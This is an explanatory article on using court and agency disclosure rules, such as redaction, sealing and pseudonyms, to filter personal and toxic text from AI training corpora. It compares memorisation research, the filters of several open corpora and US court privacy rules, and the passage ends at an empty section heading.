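# Using the Law's Disclosure Rules to Filter AI Training Data

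## What does it mean to borrow disclosure rules for training data?

A disclosure rule is a legal or official rule on what a public record may show, to whom and for how long. Courts and government agencies apply such rules whenever they publish documents about people. A court may publish a judgment but leave out a bank account number, or replace a child's name with initials. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, face similar choices about their training text, since much of it concerns real people and some of it is abusive. In *Pile of Law*, Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) proposed that developers borrow the courts' rules instead of inventing their own. The Stanford University group published the proposal with a 256GB collection of legal and administrative text, also called the Pile of Law, in which other researchers could study how the rules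 work in practice.

### What a model reads and what it repeats

A language model first learns from a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text that developers gather mostly from the web. They split the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and train the model to predict missing or upcoming tokens from the ones around them. The text includes personal details. The Pile, a widely studied general collection (not the legal one), holds 383 billion tokens. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) estimate that it contains about 12.6 million email addresses, 4.4 million IP addresses (numbers that identify devices on the internet) and 280,000 US and Canadian phone numbers.

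Most of what a model learns from its training data is general, such as grammar or common facts. Sometimes it also learns an exact sequence and can reproduce it word for word, which researchers call memorisation. The usual test is to give the model the words that came just before a passage in a training document, generate the most probable next token at each step, and check whether the output matches the original. Subramani and colleagues ran this test on 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses that they had verified by hand, with up to 80 tokens of preceding text. Pythia-6.9b, an open model from 2023, reproduced 13.6% of them exactly. The rate was highest for email addresses, at nearly 20%, and lowest for phone numbers, at under 5%. A much smaller model from the same family reproduced 2.7%.

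Repetition in the training data makes personal details much easier to extract from a model. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, tried to extract contact details that models had seen in the emails of Enron, the bankrupt energy company, and had more success with larger models and with details that occurred more often. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained their own models and planted texts in the corpus a set number of times, from zero to 256, including invented biographies and cases from the European Court of Human Rights. At 16 copies, their model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) supplied missing personal details with close to 100% accuracy if the questioner already had most of the surrounding text. Accuracy fell sharply when the questioner had only a name. The same number of copies led to weaker memorization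 in a corpus five times as large.

The team also planted differently worded versions of a biography instead of identical copies. The model could still supply the details, and at high repetition it did better than with identical copies when given only the name. This matters for court records because a litigant may appear in a complaint, an opinion and an appeal, each worded differently. Developers routinely delete duplicate documents, but that would not remove any of these.

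Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Mireshghallah and Li (2025) argue in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* that the threat of models repeating pretraining text word for word is overstated, especially for text that occurred fewer than four times. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) partly supports them, because an automatic detector found no personal information in any output Google had classed as memorised. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared the output of three open models with their complete training corpora. When the models were prompted with everyday sentences, fewer than 1% of outputs contained a run of 50 or more tokens from the corpus, compared with 9% to 14% when they were prompted with the opening of a training document. With no prompt, the share reached 41% for one model,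 OLMo 3, but the long matches were mostly code and coding exercises.

These findings are compatible. An ordinary user will seldom come across a stranger's details, but someone who already has part of a record and wants the rest is more likely to succeed, especially if the record appears repeatedly in the corpus. Not every name in a corpus is likely to leak, but it would be a mistake to rely on the low average risk, because it understates the risk to people whose details appear many times.

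Developers can reduce the risk with a filter, a rule or program that removes or alters text before training. Subramani and colleagues recommend aggressive filtering for personal details. *Borrowing from the Law to Filter Training Data for Foundation Models* (2022), a plain-language account from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes the harms developers want to prevent. A model might disclose someone's Social Security number or criminal record, or answer a question about Muslims by suggesting that they are terrorists. A model can pick up such a prejudice from thousands of texts without memorising any of them, so developers try to remove toxic text (insults, slurs, threats) as well as private text.

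Filtering also has drawbacks. Henderson and colleagues cite work showing that toxicity filters can change which groups a dataset represents. They also cite the US Census Bureau, which added random noise to published statistics to protect privacy and so introduced errors into the redrawing of congressional districts.

### One court filing in four versions

Courts have three main tools for limiting what a record shows. Sealing closes all or part of a record to the public. Redaction removes particular details from a document that the court otherwise publishes. Pseudonymisation replaces a name with initials or an invented name and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. The filing below is fictional.

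| Version | What the public can read |
|---|---|
| As filed | Maria Keller, born 14 March 1989, sues Northfield Storage, Inc. Her supervisor, Paul Dent, sexually assaulted her at the Dayton warehouse on 3 May 2021. Her son Leo, aged nine, found her injured. She asks the company to pay damages into account 4471 0093 8825. Ruth Amadi, attorney for the plaintiff. |
| Redacted | Maria Keller, born [redacted], sues Northfield Storage, Inc. Her supervisor, Paul Dent, sexually assaulted her at the Dayton warehouse on 3 May 2021. Her son [redacted], aged nine, found her injured. She asks the company to pay damages into account [redacted]. Ruth Amadi, attorney for the plaintiff. |
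| Redacted and pseudonymised | Jane Doe, born [redacted], sues Northfield Storage, Inc. Her supervisor, Paul Dent, sexually assaulted her at the Dayton warehouse on 3 May 2021. Her son [redacted], aged nine, found her injured. She asks the company to pay damages into account [redacted]. Ruth Amadi, attorney for the plaintiff. |
| Sealed | Document 1: filed under seal. |

The attorney's name remains in every version except the sealed one. It identifies her but does her no harm, because signing court papers is her job. Henderson and colleagues define potentially sensitive information (PSI) as information that could violate a person's privacy interests, and they give a lawyer's office contact details as an example of identifying information that is not sensitive. A filter that deletes all identifying information will therefore delete more than privacy requires.

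The deletions also rest on different kinds of rule. The rule against printing account numbers is a bright-line rule, meaning it applies regardless of circumstances, so a clerk can strike out the number without knowing anything about the case. The name "Jane Doe" depends on a contextual rule. US courts ordinarily print the names of adults who sue, but they generally permit a pseudonym when a party alleges sexual assault, so somebody has to read the filing to know whether it contains that allegation.

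Anonymisation means altering a text so that nobody can reasonably identify the people in it. Pseudonymisation falls short of this. For example, anyone who worked at the Dayton warehouse in May 2021 could probably guess who Jane Doe is.

Each of these tools has a counterpart in preparing training data. A developer can drop a whole document, which resembles sealing, remove certain strings of text, or replace real names with invented ones. But developers have no settled view of when to use each method.

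### The argument for borrowing

Henderson and colleagues began with a complaint about current practice. They compared the papers behind five major pretraining efforts, including GPT-3, and none reported a filter for sensitive personal information. Filters for toxic text existed but varied from team to team. What to remove was, in effect, up to whoever built the dataset. The case for turning to the law runs roughly as follows:

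1. A developer who filters text trades openness against harm. Too little filtering exposes or insults people, and too much strips out text that the model needs to be accurate and useful.
2. Courts and governments make the same trade whenever they release documents about individuals.
3. They have worked out their answers over a long time, through legislation, regulation and litigation, with judges, legislators and policymakers arguing in settings open to public scrutiny.
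4. Developers should therefore adopt those answers as minimum standards. There is, in the paper's phrase, "no need to reinvent law".

The argument rests on how the rules came about and does not require them to be the best possible rules. This approach is sensible because it gives developers much more to point to than a private list of banned words would. A developer who keeps children's names out of a corpus because nearly every legal system withholds them can cite reasons that other people have debated and can still contest.

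The analogy is weak in treating courts and developers as making the same tradeoff. Courts open their records largely so that the public can watch the courts, while a company trains a model to build a product. Both weigh openness against harm, but for different purposes, so a balance that is right for one could be wrong for the other. The analogy shows that courts have relevant experience, but we need a further argument to show that their conclusions apply unchanged to training data.

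How a developer would borrow disclosure rules depends on the kind of information. Henderson and colleagues conclude that it is virtually always appropriate to detect and redact juvenile names, dates of birth, and account and identity numbers. These are bright-line rules that a developer could apply to any corpus, legal or not. Other rules vary by country. For example, US courts print the names of people in ordinary civil cases, but German courts do not. Where countries differ, Henderson and colleagues advise developers to start from the jurisdiction whose values they share. For rules that depend on context, they suggest that a program could learn from court records when courts hide a name, with removal requests from the people concerned as a stopgap.

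US federal courts bar full dates of birth from public filings even when the date is already public elsewhere. The paper argues that, by the same reasoning, a developer may have grounds to remove personal details from training text taken from web pages that anyone can already read.

The proposal handles toxic language the same way. Professional rules forbid lawyers and judges from using racial slurs but let them quote slurs as evidence, and the proposal treats these rules, too, as a minimum standard for developers.

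The researchers write that legal rules are neither "optimal nor monolithic". They acknowledge that US courts apply the standards for sealing and pseudonyms inconsistently, and that parties misuse them. They focus on the United States because they had expertise and available data there. The main online repository of British and Irish judgments, for instance, forbids others to store its pages. They describe their experiments as demonstrations meant to set a research agenda. Because the US system favors openness more than the others they examined, they offer its court rules only as a minimum standard.

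That floor is low because US federal courts almost never remove a criminal case from the public record. A filter that followed their rules exactly would leave an adult defendant's full name next to the charge indefinitely, while the same text could breach German rules a few years after the defendant's sentence ended. A developer who met the US standard would have removed identity numbers, children's names and very little else. According to Henderson and colleagues, even this would have gone beyond much of the practice at the time. That is probably mostly because developers were filtering so little.

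### What is in the Pile of Law

The collection that accompanied the paper draws on 35 sources and holds about 10 million documents, or roughly 30 billion words, nearly all in English. Three sources make up about three quarters of it by size: US court opinions (79GB), filings from US court dockets (70GB) and a large set of contracts (42GB). The rest includes statutes, congressional hearings, tax rulings, credit card agreements, the world's constitutions, debates in the European Parliament and about 185,000 letters and other papers of the American founders. According to the *Dataset Card for Pile of Law*, the description that accompanies the download, an update in January 2023 added decisions of US patent examiners, among other things, and brought the uncompressed files to about 290GB.

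The collection has two intended uses. Developers could train models for legal work on it, which might one day help people who cannot afford a lawyer. Researchers could also use it to study filtering, because every document came from a body that had already applied its own rules on what to publish. The paper calls this an implicit filter. No label explains that a name was removed because of an asylum claim, for example, but comparing sources can reveal the pattern. Three of the sources show how much these filters differ.

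The US Board of Veterans' Appeals hears cases from veterans whom the government has denied disability or other benefits. The collection holds about 840,000 of its decisions. Most depend on how severe a disability is or whether it began during military service, so they contain a lot of medical history. Under a federal regulation, the board removes all personal identifiers, including the veteran's name, before it publishes a decision, but the medical details remain.

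Federal court filings, of which the collection has about 2 million, follow nearly the opposite rule. The parties' names and allegations are public by default. Federal rules require partial redaction only of Social Security and taxpayer numbers, dates of birth, minors' names, and financial account numbers, and a person who wants more protection has to persuade a judge. If a veteran who had appealed to the board also sued a hospital in federal court, the filings would normally include both the veteran's name and injuries.

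The third example involves no court or agency. The authors included about 147,000 threads from two legal advice forums on Reddit because they wanted questions and answers in plain English. The forums' rules forbid identifying information, and moderators enforce them. The authors also dropped posts that a profanity detector flagged and kept only those with at least one answer that had more than eight net upvotes. The result may well be clean, but no legislature debated the forums' rules and no judge applied them, so the claim that the filter rests on public deliberation does not hold for this source or for several smaller ones. For the founders' letters, the authors found no formal rules at all.

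A legal rule does not guarantee that people followed it. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that sensitive material may have escaped official scrutiny. CourtListener, the online archive that supplied the court opinions and many of the filings, runs its own search for Social Security numbers that the courts missed, and the researchers ran another with Microsoft's Presidio software. They also ask users not to let search engines index the text, and they accept takedown requests.

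### Why the authors left most names in

Apart from that search for Social Security numbers, the researchers redacted almost nothing, which follows from their position. If the publishing body has already balanced privacy against openness, deleting more with three dozen lines of code would override the judgement that the researchers want developers to respect. Some courts also ask anyone who reproduces their documents to take care that the copies are accurate, and a program that searches for personal details may delete a fact or a legal citation by mistake.

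The paper's best example is a sentence that begins "In *Brown*, Justice Warren wrote". In the United States and other common law countries, judges decide cases partly by reference to earlier ones, which lawyers call by the names of the parties. Any American lawyer recognises *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against racial segregation in public schools, and Earl Warren, who wrote it. A filter that removes every name turns the words into "In [blank], Justice [blank] wrote". Readers can no longer tell which case the sentence concerns, and a model trained on thousands of such sentences would have trouble learning which rule came from where. Removing the names also protects no one, since Warren was writing as a public official and "Brown" here refers to a precedent.

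A better filter would have to rely on the surrounding words to distinguish Brown the precedent from a Ms Brown who is claiming asylum. The collection was meant to let researchers try to build such filters from it. Masking every name would have undermined that attempt by erasing the difference between cases in which a court printed a name and those in which it wrote "Jane Doe".

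## How do developers filter private and toxic text today?

Henderson and colleagues found no filter for sensitive personal information in five pretraining efforts: CCNet, C4, GPT-3, Gopher and The Pile. All five removed duplicate text, and four also screened for quality, for example by dropping very short pages or by training a program to tell curated writing from ordinary web text. C4 filtered toxic text with a word list, and Gopher used Google SafeSearch, which hides explicit search results. The Pile excluded whole sources as explicit or racist but did not assess how much sensitive information the remaining sources held, even though some of it came from websites where users may have expected to stay anonymous. The CCNet and GPT-3 papers reported no toxicity filter.

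That was true in 2022, but the makers of large open corpora now filter personal details from at least part of their data. They mostly remove details that a program can detect with little computation.

### Three tools and where they fail

Pattern matching is the simplest tool. The developer writes a regular expression, which is a formula for a string of characters. The formula for an email address might describe some letters or digits, an @ sign, more letters, a full stop and an ending such as "com". A program then deletes any text that fits the formula or replaces it with a marker. Pattern matching needs no training and always gives the same result, but it does not take the meaning of the text into account.

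Name recognition uses a program trained on texts in which people marked the names. It labels each word as a person, a place, an organisation or none of these, based on the word and its neighbours. For example, a capitalised word after "Ms" is probably a person's name. The developer then chooses which kinds of name to remove.

A toxicity classifier, a program that scores how offensive or hateful a text is, takes more preparation:

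1. People, or another language model, label sample texts as toxic or harmless.
2. Software turns each sample into a list of numbers that reflects its wording.
3. Training adjusts the classifier until its scores separate the toxic samples from the harmless ones.
4. The classifier scores every document in the corpus, and the developer drops those above a chosen cut-off.

Suppose all three tools meet this invented blog post:

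> A school caretaker has admitted calling Joy Mercer "worthless trash", and the judge, citing *Hart v. Stone*, let her claim go ahead. Joy is the only girl in the chess club at Elm Road School. You can reach her mother at a.mercer@example.com or on five five five, 0142. The school runs release 10.4.12.7 of its attendance software. If you ask me, families like the Mercers would be happier in some other town.

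| Tool | Rightly catches | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | The email address | The software release number, which has the form of an IP address | The phone number, because half of it is in words |
| Name recognition | Joy Mercer | Hart and Stone, who appear only as the name of a precedent | "The only girl in the chess club at Elm Road School", which identifies Joy without naming her |
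| Toxicity classifier | Nothing | The opening sentence, which reports an insult | The closing sentence, which is hostile but contains no rude word |

Standard patterns would give exactly these results. Name recognisers and classifiers vary more, and toxicity classifiers often disagree with one another, so their rows show typical errors. Fixing one kind of error usually makes the other worse. A looser phone pattern would catch the half-written number, but it would also match more prices, dates and serial numbers. The classifier's false alarm can remove much more text than the insult itself, because developers generally use the score to drop the whole document, so one quoted insult could remove a long court opinion from the corpus.

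### What four open corpora remove

Two of the large open corpora from 2025 contain court records. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) describe eight terabytes of openly licensed text from 30 sources, including 6.7 million US court cases. Before training their own models on it, they used regular expressions to replace email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with markers in most of the sources. They did not do this for old books or for documents from the US Government Publishing Office, which include transcripts of congressional hearings.

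To reduce what they call toxic or inappropriate content, the same team used two small classifiers trained on a public set of labelled comments. They set the cut-off separately for each source, using 0.1 for court cases and no toxicity filter for patents or British parliamentary debates. In the Caselaw Access Project, a digitised collection of American decisions from Harvard's law library, this filter and a minimum length together removed about 184,000 of 6.9 million documents, or 2.7%. The published counts do not separate the short documents from the toxic ones, so readers cannot tell how many opinions were removed because a judge had quoted an insult.

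*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) drew on the same American court collections for a multilingual corpus of about two trillion tokens. It cites privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as the reason for removing personal details. It used Presidio, the Microsoft software that the Pile of Law had also used, to find phone numbers, email addresses, IP addresses, web addresses and IBANs (international bank account numbers). With its basic settings, Presidio recognised only 55% to 60% of the texts containing phone numbers, because people write phone numbers in so many ways. Custom patterns raised the figure to 85%.

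The team replaced each detail with an invented but realistic one, reasoning that markers would distort the text and might leave a model less able to handle real addresses and numbers. The invented details also make it hard for someone who extracts a phone number from a model trained on the corpus to tell whether it is a real one that the filter missed.

Langlais and colleagues built their own toxicity classifier, Celadon, which scores five kinds of content: bias about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability, as well as violence or abuse. They were mainly worried about old books and newspapers, whose language often falls short of modern standards, and they warn that Celadon may not work on web text without adaptation.

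*Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open Swiss model, describes a corpus drawn mostly from web crawls in more than 1,800 languages. The developers used regular expressions to replace email addresses, IP addresses and IBANs so that the model could not memorise them. They did not apply these patterns to mathematics or computer code, where they raised too many false alarms, like the software release number in the blog post. They also trained toxicity classifiers for nine languages and removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each.

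A fixed share is easy to apply, but it does not depend on how much toxic text a language's web pages contain. If only 1% of the pages in one language are abusive, the filter still removes 5%. The developers also did not apply the filter to collections of educational web pages, which they regarded as already clean. One of these collections supplied most of the English text in the first third of the larger model's training.

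The Apertus developers also filtered their data using robots.txt files, in which many websites list the pages that automated crawlers should not visit. They applied the January 2025 versions of these files to web snapshots going back to 2013, which removed about 8% of their English text and 4% of their text in other languages. During training, they gave the model no feedback on about one token in 50 in each passage, so that it would have to guess those tokens when reproducing the passage. They found that this prevented word-for-word recall even of texts the model had seen 128 times. It may be less effective at keeping a model from learning facts that recur in different wording, since the models in the Hubble experiments learned such facts from reworded biographies.

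The most elaborate privacy filter of the four is in *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI and their training corpus, Dolma 3. The filter applies only to PDF files, which make up about 14% of the main training mix. The developers found that they could not judge a personal detail without knowing what sort of document it was in. A conference paper and a bank statement may both give a person's name and employer, but only the paper's author meant to publish them. They settled on one question: "is this document type intended for public dissemination?" The procedure has three steps:

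1. A language model, Gemma 3 12B, reads the first page and decides whether it contains sensitive details such as a government ID number, or links medical, employment or similar information to a particular person.
2. A smaller model reads the first 5,000 characters and describes the type of document.
3. A set of rules, which the developers worked out with human annotators, combines the two answers and decides whether to drop the document.

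This removed 4.9% of the PDFs. Web pages make up about three quarters of the mix. For these, the report's main account describes a blocklist of spam and adult sites and several quality checks, but no step for handling personal details.

The PDF filter comes closer than the other three to a contextual rule, because its result depends on the document's purpose. It would probably still let through nearly every court opinion, since courts write opinions for publication. The filter sorts by type of document, so it doesn't account for the particular person and how publication would affect them, which a judge considers when granting a pseudonym.

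### How this compares with the courts' minimum

Pattern-based filters and US federal court rules cover very different details. The table compares what the rules require people to redact, fully or partly, from ordinary filings with what the three teams that used patterns report removing.

| Detail | Federal court filings | Common Pile | Common Corpus | Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
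| IP addresses | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Phone numbers | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Financial account numbers | Yes | No | IBANs only | IBANs only |
| Social Security numbers | Yes | No | No | No |
| Dates of birth | Yes | No | No | No |
| Children's names | Yes | No | No | No |

The only overlap is in bank accounts, and it is small because American banks do not use IBANs. None of the three teams describes a pattern for catching the account number in Maria Keller's fictional filing. The court records in the Common Pile and Common Corpus have already been through the courts' own redaction, but the rest of the text has not. A child's name or a date of birth on an ordinary web page would normally stay in the data.

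None of the four teams cites a disclosure rule when describing its filtering. Langlais and colleagues appeal to data protection law, and *Apertus* refers to the EU's AI Act and a legal assessment under Swiss law. These legal reasons concern what a developer may do with data rather than what a court would print.

These corpora therefore show little sign of the 2022 proposal's influence. *Common Corpus* cites the Pile of Law only as the original publisher of a set of US patent office documents that it includes. Privacy filtering has become more common since 2022, but nothing in the four papers connects this change to the proposal. The sample is also small, and it is favourable because the corpora's makers chose to publish their methods and most advertise their compliance with the law.

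Much less is known about how the leading closed laboratories filter their data. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) note in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* that companies often do not disclose what data they train on. A closed laboratory's filters may be much better than any of these, or worse, but outsiders cannot check because they do not have the training data.

### The CommonPool audit

The audit by Hong and colleagues shows how poorly a published filter can work. They studied DataComp CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion images with accompanying text that its curators released in 2023 for training image models. Because CommonPool pairs images with text, the audit's figures don't directly measure the error rates of text filters. But the curators gathered it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that also supplies much of the text in Dolma 3 and the Apertus corpus.

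The team of computer scientists and legal scholars conducted what it calls a legally grounded audit, examining what kinds of personal information the collection contained and how well the curators' cleaning had dealt with it. Privacy law guided the search, and the team used the results to work out which laws might apply, including US state privacy laws and data protection laws elsewhere.

The curators warned in their documentation that sensitive data was highly likely to be present. They ran filters for explicit images and text, and supplied download software that blurs every detected face unless the user turns the blurring off. People could also search for their own images through an outside service and ask for their removal.

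The auditors still found credit card numbers and passport numbers. They estimated that at least 136,000 images showed people's résumés, and that the face detector had missed at least 100 million images of real human faces. Those missed images make up less than 1% of the collection, but only because the collection is so large. In the curators' own tests, the detector found about 91% of faces, while a commercial product from Amazon found 94%. Hong and colleagues think it plausible that the curators chose the weaker detector because it was efficient and free.

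The blurring also created a new risk. To make it work, the curators published the position of every detected face, and anyone can use those positions to extract the faces. Blurring faces also doesn't make résumés anonymous, because their text identifies their owners.

Hong and colleagues use these results to argue against treating "publicly available" data as free to use. Privacy laws often exempt such data, and the researchers want lawmakers to rethink the exemption so that these laws meaningfully limit AI built on indiscriminate scraping. They argue that the person in a photograph is often not the person who uploaded it, and may not know that it is online. CommonPool also draws on snapshots from 2014 to 2022, and many sites began to restrict AI crawlers only in 2023, so a page's presence in the archive is poor evidence that anyone agreed to its use in training.

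The auditors argue that opt-outs do not solve the problem because people must first discover that they are in the collection. They mention someone who found their own medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier and similar collection, and asked for their removal. One of LAION's authors replied that the website hosting the images was responsible, since the dataset contained only links. Users had also downloaded the DataComp datasets more than 2.2 million times. The curators intended CommonPool for academic research, but its licence does not prohibit commercial use. The auditors conclude that dealing with a widely used dataset may be more effective than dealing with every model trained on it.

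The argument about consent is convincing, and it reaches the same conclusion that Henderson and colleagues drew from how courts treat birth dates. The remedy is harder to design, because a narrower exemption could also hinder auditors, who have to collect the same data to examine it. The Apertus developers deal with the timing problem by applying 2025 opt-outs to older snapshots, but website operators set robots.txt, and the people described on their pages have no say in it.

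### Is current practice ad hoc?

Henderson and colleagues called the filtering of 2022 ad hoc. Developers today take care over their filters. Kandpal and colleagues publish their cut-offs for each source, the Apertus developers released their toxicity classifiers, and the Olmo team revised its list of document types with human annotators. But filtering is still ad hoc in the sense that each team decides for itself which details matter and how much toxic text is too much. A person whose details remain in a corpus has no shared standard to appeal to. For example, no one has argued publicly that 0.1 is the right cut-off score for a court opinion or that 5% is the right share for Polish.

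Developers have a reasonable case for keeping filters simple, first because simple filters run faster. Langlais and colleagues report that Celadon scores 100,000 samples in five minutes, while a general language model of similar accuracy needs 3.4 hours. At those speeds, and without running machines in parallel, one pass through the 517 million documents in Common Corpus would take Celadon about 18 days and the larger model about two years. The Olmo team was able to have language models read the openings of some 156 million PDFs, but its pool of web pages was more than 60 times as large.

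Simple filters are also easier to reproduce and criticise. Two teams that run the same regular expression over the same text will get the same result, and anyone who doubts it can read the expression. A filter that uses a language model to classify text is harder to inspect, and a small change in the prompt may change the result.

These arguments justify leaving out only some of the courts' rules. To protect children's names, a program must work out from the surrounding text that a person is a child, which no pattern can do reliably. Social Security numbers, however, have a fixed format of three, two and four digits, so searching for them takes almost no computation, and both CourtListener and Pile of Law searched for them. Such a search would raise some false alarms, but so do the IP address searches that all three pattern-based teams already run.

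## What do US courts and agencies withhold, and how well do they keep to it?

US federal courts redact only a short list of details because redaction is an exception to a general right of access. American courts have long recognised a common-law right to inspect and copy court records, which judges developed case by case without a statute. Discussions of its scope usually start with the Supreme Court's decision in *Nixon v. Warner Communications, Inc.* (1978).

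### The right to inspect court records

The case arose from the Watergate scandal. Prosecutors played about 22 hours of President Richard Nixon's office tapes at the trial of several of his former aides. The court gave reporters transcripts, and newspapers printed them widely. Broadcasters and Warner Communications then asked for copies of the tapes to air and sell.

The justices agreed that people have a general right to see court records, and that this right is wider than its English counterpart. American courts generally did not require people to have an ownership interest in a document or to need it as evidence. They accepted a citizen's wish to keep watch on public agencies, or a newspaper's plan to write about them, as reason enough.

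The right to see court records has limits because every court controls its own files. The Supreme Court listed older cases in which judges refused access. In 1893 a Rhode Island court would not let its records be "used to gratify private spite or promote public scandal" by exposing the details of a divorce. Other courts, as far back as the 1880s, refused to let the press use their files as a source of libellous statements, or to release business information that could harm a litigant's competitive position.

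These refusals depended on what someone might do with the record. The Rhode Island judges objected to using divorce records for spite and scandal, but did not hold that divorces were secret. Modern redaction rules instead list the kinds of detail to remove, regardless of who is reading or why.

Nixon won by five votes to four. Congress had set up a separate procedure for releasing his recordings, and the majority treated that as decisive. John Sirica, one of the trial judges who handled the request, had also worried that mass-marketed recordings would prejudice the convicted aides, who were appealing. A court may therefore withhold copies of something it has already played in public. The justices found too few older cases to define the right fully, and left each decision to the trial judge's discretion.

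### When a judge seals a document

Lower courts have since built more detailed tests, which also draw on the First Amendment's protection of speech and the press. There is no single national version. In the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, the leading case is *Lugosch v. Pyramid Company of Onondaga* (2006). A judge there works through these steps:

1. The judge asks whether the document is relevant to the court's work in deciding the case. If it is, the public presumptively has a right to see it.
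2. The judge decides how strong that presumption is. It is strongest for papers that help determine the parties' rights, and weak for papers that play little part in any decision.
3. The judge weighs the presumption against competing interests, such as the privacy of people outside the case or the safety of a police investigation.
4. If the First Amendment right also applies, the judge may seal the document only after making specific findings that a higher value requires it, and may seal no more than necessary.

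The appeals court for the western states instead requires "compelling reasons" to seal papers closely connected to the merits of a case, but only "good cause" to seal the rest.

Under either test, a judge would be unlikely to seal all of Maria Keller's fictional complaint against Northfield Storage. A pseudonym and a few redactions would protect her and still let the public learn what she accuses the company of.

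Courts seldom seal entire civil cases. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, found that they had sealed fewer than 1% of those filed in 2006. The evidence that courts seal too much concerns documents in otherwise open cases. In 2019 Reuters examined 115 of the largest product-liability litigations of the previous 20 years, each of which grouped many similar claims before a federal judge. It found that judges had sealed evidence about public health and safety in about half of them, and gave no explanation in 85% of those.

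The adversarial system does little to prevent this. A company wants to protect its reputation, and a plaintiff may accept secrecy in return for documents or a settlement, so often nobody argues for public access. This is a problem for anyone who wants to borrow from sealing practice, because a judge may have sealed an exhibit after weighing the interests and finding a serious risk of harm, or only because both sides asked.

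A national standard might help. In 2020 the law professor Eugene Volokh, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press and the Electronic Frontier Foundation proposed one, a new Civil Rule 5.3. It would have required judges everywhere to justify secrecy in the same way, even when the parties agreed on it. The main difficulty is that appeals courts already have their own tests, based partly on the Constitution, which a procedural rule cannot override.

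The debate has also come to involve discovery, when the parties exchange documents privately. A judge can order the parties to keep those documents confidential on a fairly weak showing, and parties often want the same secrecy when they later file them in court. A draft report to Congress by the Judicial Conference (2026), the body of judges that sets policy for the federal courts, describes a 2023 request from the group Lawyers for Civil Justice for a broad review of privacy in civil litigation. In 2025 the group narrowed its request to documents that people produce in discovery or under subpoena, and the civil rules committee decided to monitor developments. The amendments that the courts published in August 2026 do not include a sealing standard.

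Federal judges can also strike offensive material from a filing and, in rare cases, expunge a record, but people who want to keep their identity private more often ask to use a pseudonym.

### When a judge hides a name

A plaintiff needs the judge's permission to sue as Jane Doe. *Sealed Plaintiff v. Sealed Defendant* (2008), from the same New York-based appeals court, requires judges to balance the plaintiff's interest in anonymity against the public's interest in disclosure and any unfairness to the defendant. The court listed ten factors and said judges could consider others. A judge might weigh the factors in Maria Keller's fictional case as follows.

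| Factor | Maria Keller's case |
|---|---|
| Is the subject highly sensitive and personal? | Yes, she alleges sexual assault |
| Could naming her lead to retaliation against her or innocent people? | Possibly, if her supervisor has threatened her or her son |
| Would naming her cause other harm, including the harm she is suing over? | Publicity could add to her distress |
| Is she especially vulnerable, for example because of her age? | Probably not, since she is an adult |
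| Is she suing the government or a private party? | A private company, which weighs against anonymity |
| Would anonymity be unfair to the defendant? | The company knows who she is, but its supervisor is publicly accused by name |
| Has she kept her identity confidential so far? | Not if she has given interviews |
| Would naming her serve the public's interest in the case? | Perhaps a little, if it prompted witnesses to come forward |
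| Is the public's interest in her identity unusually weak, for example because the dispute is purely legal? | No, the parties dispute the facts |
| Could the court protect her in another way? | It could seal her medical records but print her name |

The factors have no fixed weights, so two careful judges could disagree about her. Other courts use shorter and apparently stricter tests. The Judicial Conference's *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2026) quotes one shared by the appeals courts based in Atlanta and Denver. That test allows anonymity only in exceptional cases that involve highly sensitive matters, a real danger of physical harm, or an injury that disclosure itself would cause, and a risk of "some embarrassment" is not enough.

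Several of the ten answers depend on facts outside the complaint, such as whether the plaintiff has given interviews or received threats. A filter that reads only the complaint could recognise an allegation of sexual assault, which is often the most important factor, but it could not carry out the whole balancing test.

### What filers must shorten

Most redaction in federal court follows fixed rules rather than a case-by-case balancing of interests. The E-Government Act of 2002 directed the courts to write privacy rules for electronic filing, and these took effect in December 2007. They are Civil Rule 5.2, Criminal Rule 49.1, and similar rules for bankruptcy and appeals. The table shows what a public filing may contain now and what it could contain if the courts adopt the amendments they published in 2026.

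| Detail | Allowed now | Allowed under the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security number or individual taxpayer number | Last four digits | Nothing |
| Employer identification number | The whole number | Nothing |
| Date of birth | Year | Year |
| Name of a person known to be a minor | Initials | A pseudonym |
| Financial account number | Last four digits | Last four digits |
| Home address (criminal cases only) | City and state | City and state |

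The current rules shorten every detail they cover and delete none, so the redacted version of Maria Keller's complaint shown earlier went further than the law requires. Under Rule 5.2, her lawyer could have written that she was born in 1989, that a boy identified by his initials found her injured, and that the company should pay into an account ending in 8825. In a civil case, the lawyer could also have included her full home address.

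A birth year still helps to distinguish two people with the same name, and the last digits of an account number let the parties refer to the right account. An AI developer has less need for these details, but a filter that removed only what Rule 5.2 requires would leave a name, a birth year and four digits of a Social Security number in the same document.

The person who files a document, usually a lawyer, must redact it. Court clerks do not check each filing, although the electronic system displays the question "have you redacted?" before it accepts one. A committee of the Judicial Conference has urged the courts to build automatic help with redaction review into their new case management system.

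Filers who need the full details on record can file an unredacted copy under seal. Alternatively, they can file a sealed list that pairs each hidden detail with a label, such as "Account A", and use the label in public documents. These labels resemble the placeholders that developers put into training text, except that the court keeps a record of what each label stands for.

The rules also contain large exemptions. Filers need not redact the record of an agency proceeding or the official record of a state court case, and prisoners who challenge their detention without a lawyer need not redact their filings. People who file their own details openly lose the protection for those details. In criminal cases, the exemptions cover documents such as arrest warrants and charging papers. A full Social Security number in a federal file is therefore not always a violation.

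A judge with good cause can order redactions beyond the standard list in a particular case, or limit online access to a document for people who are not parties to it.

### Immigration and benefits cases

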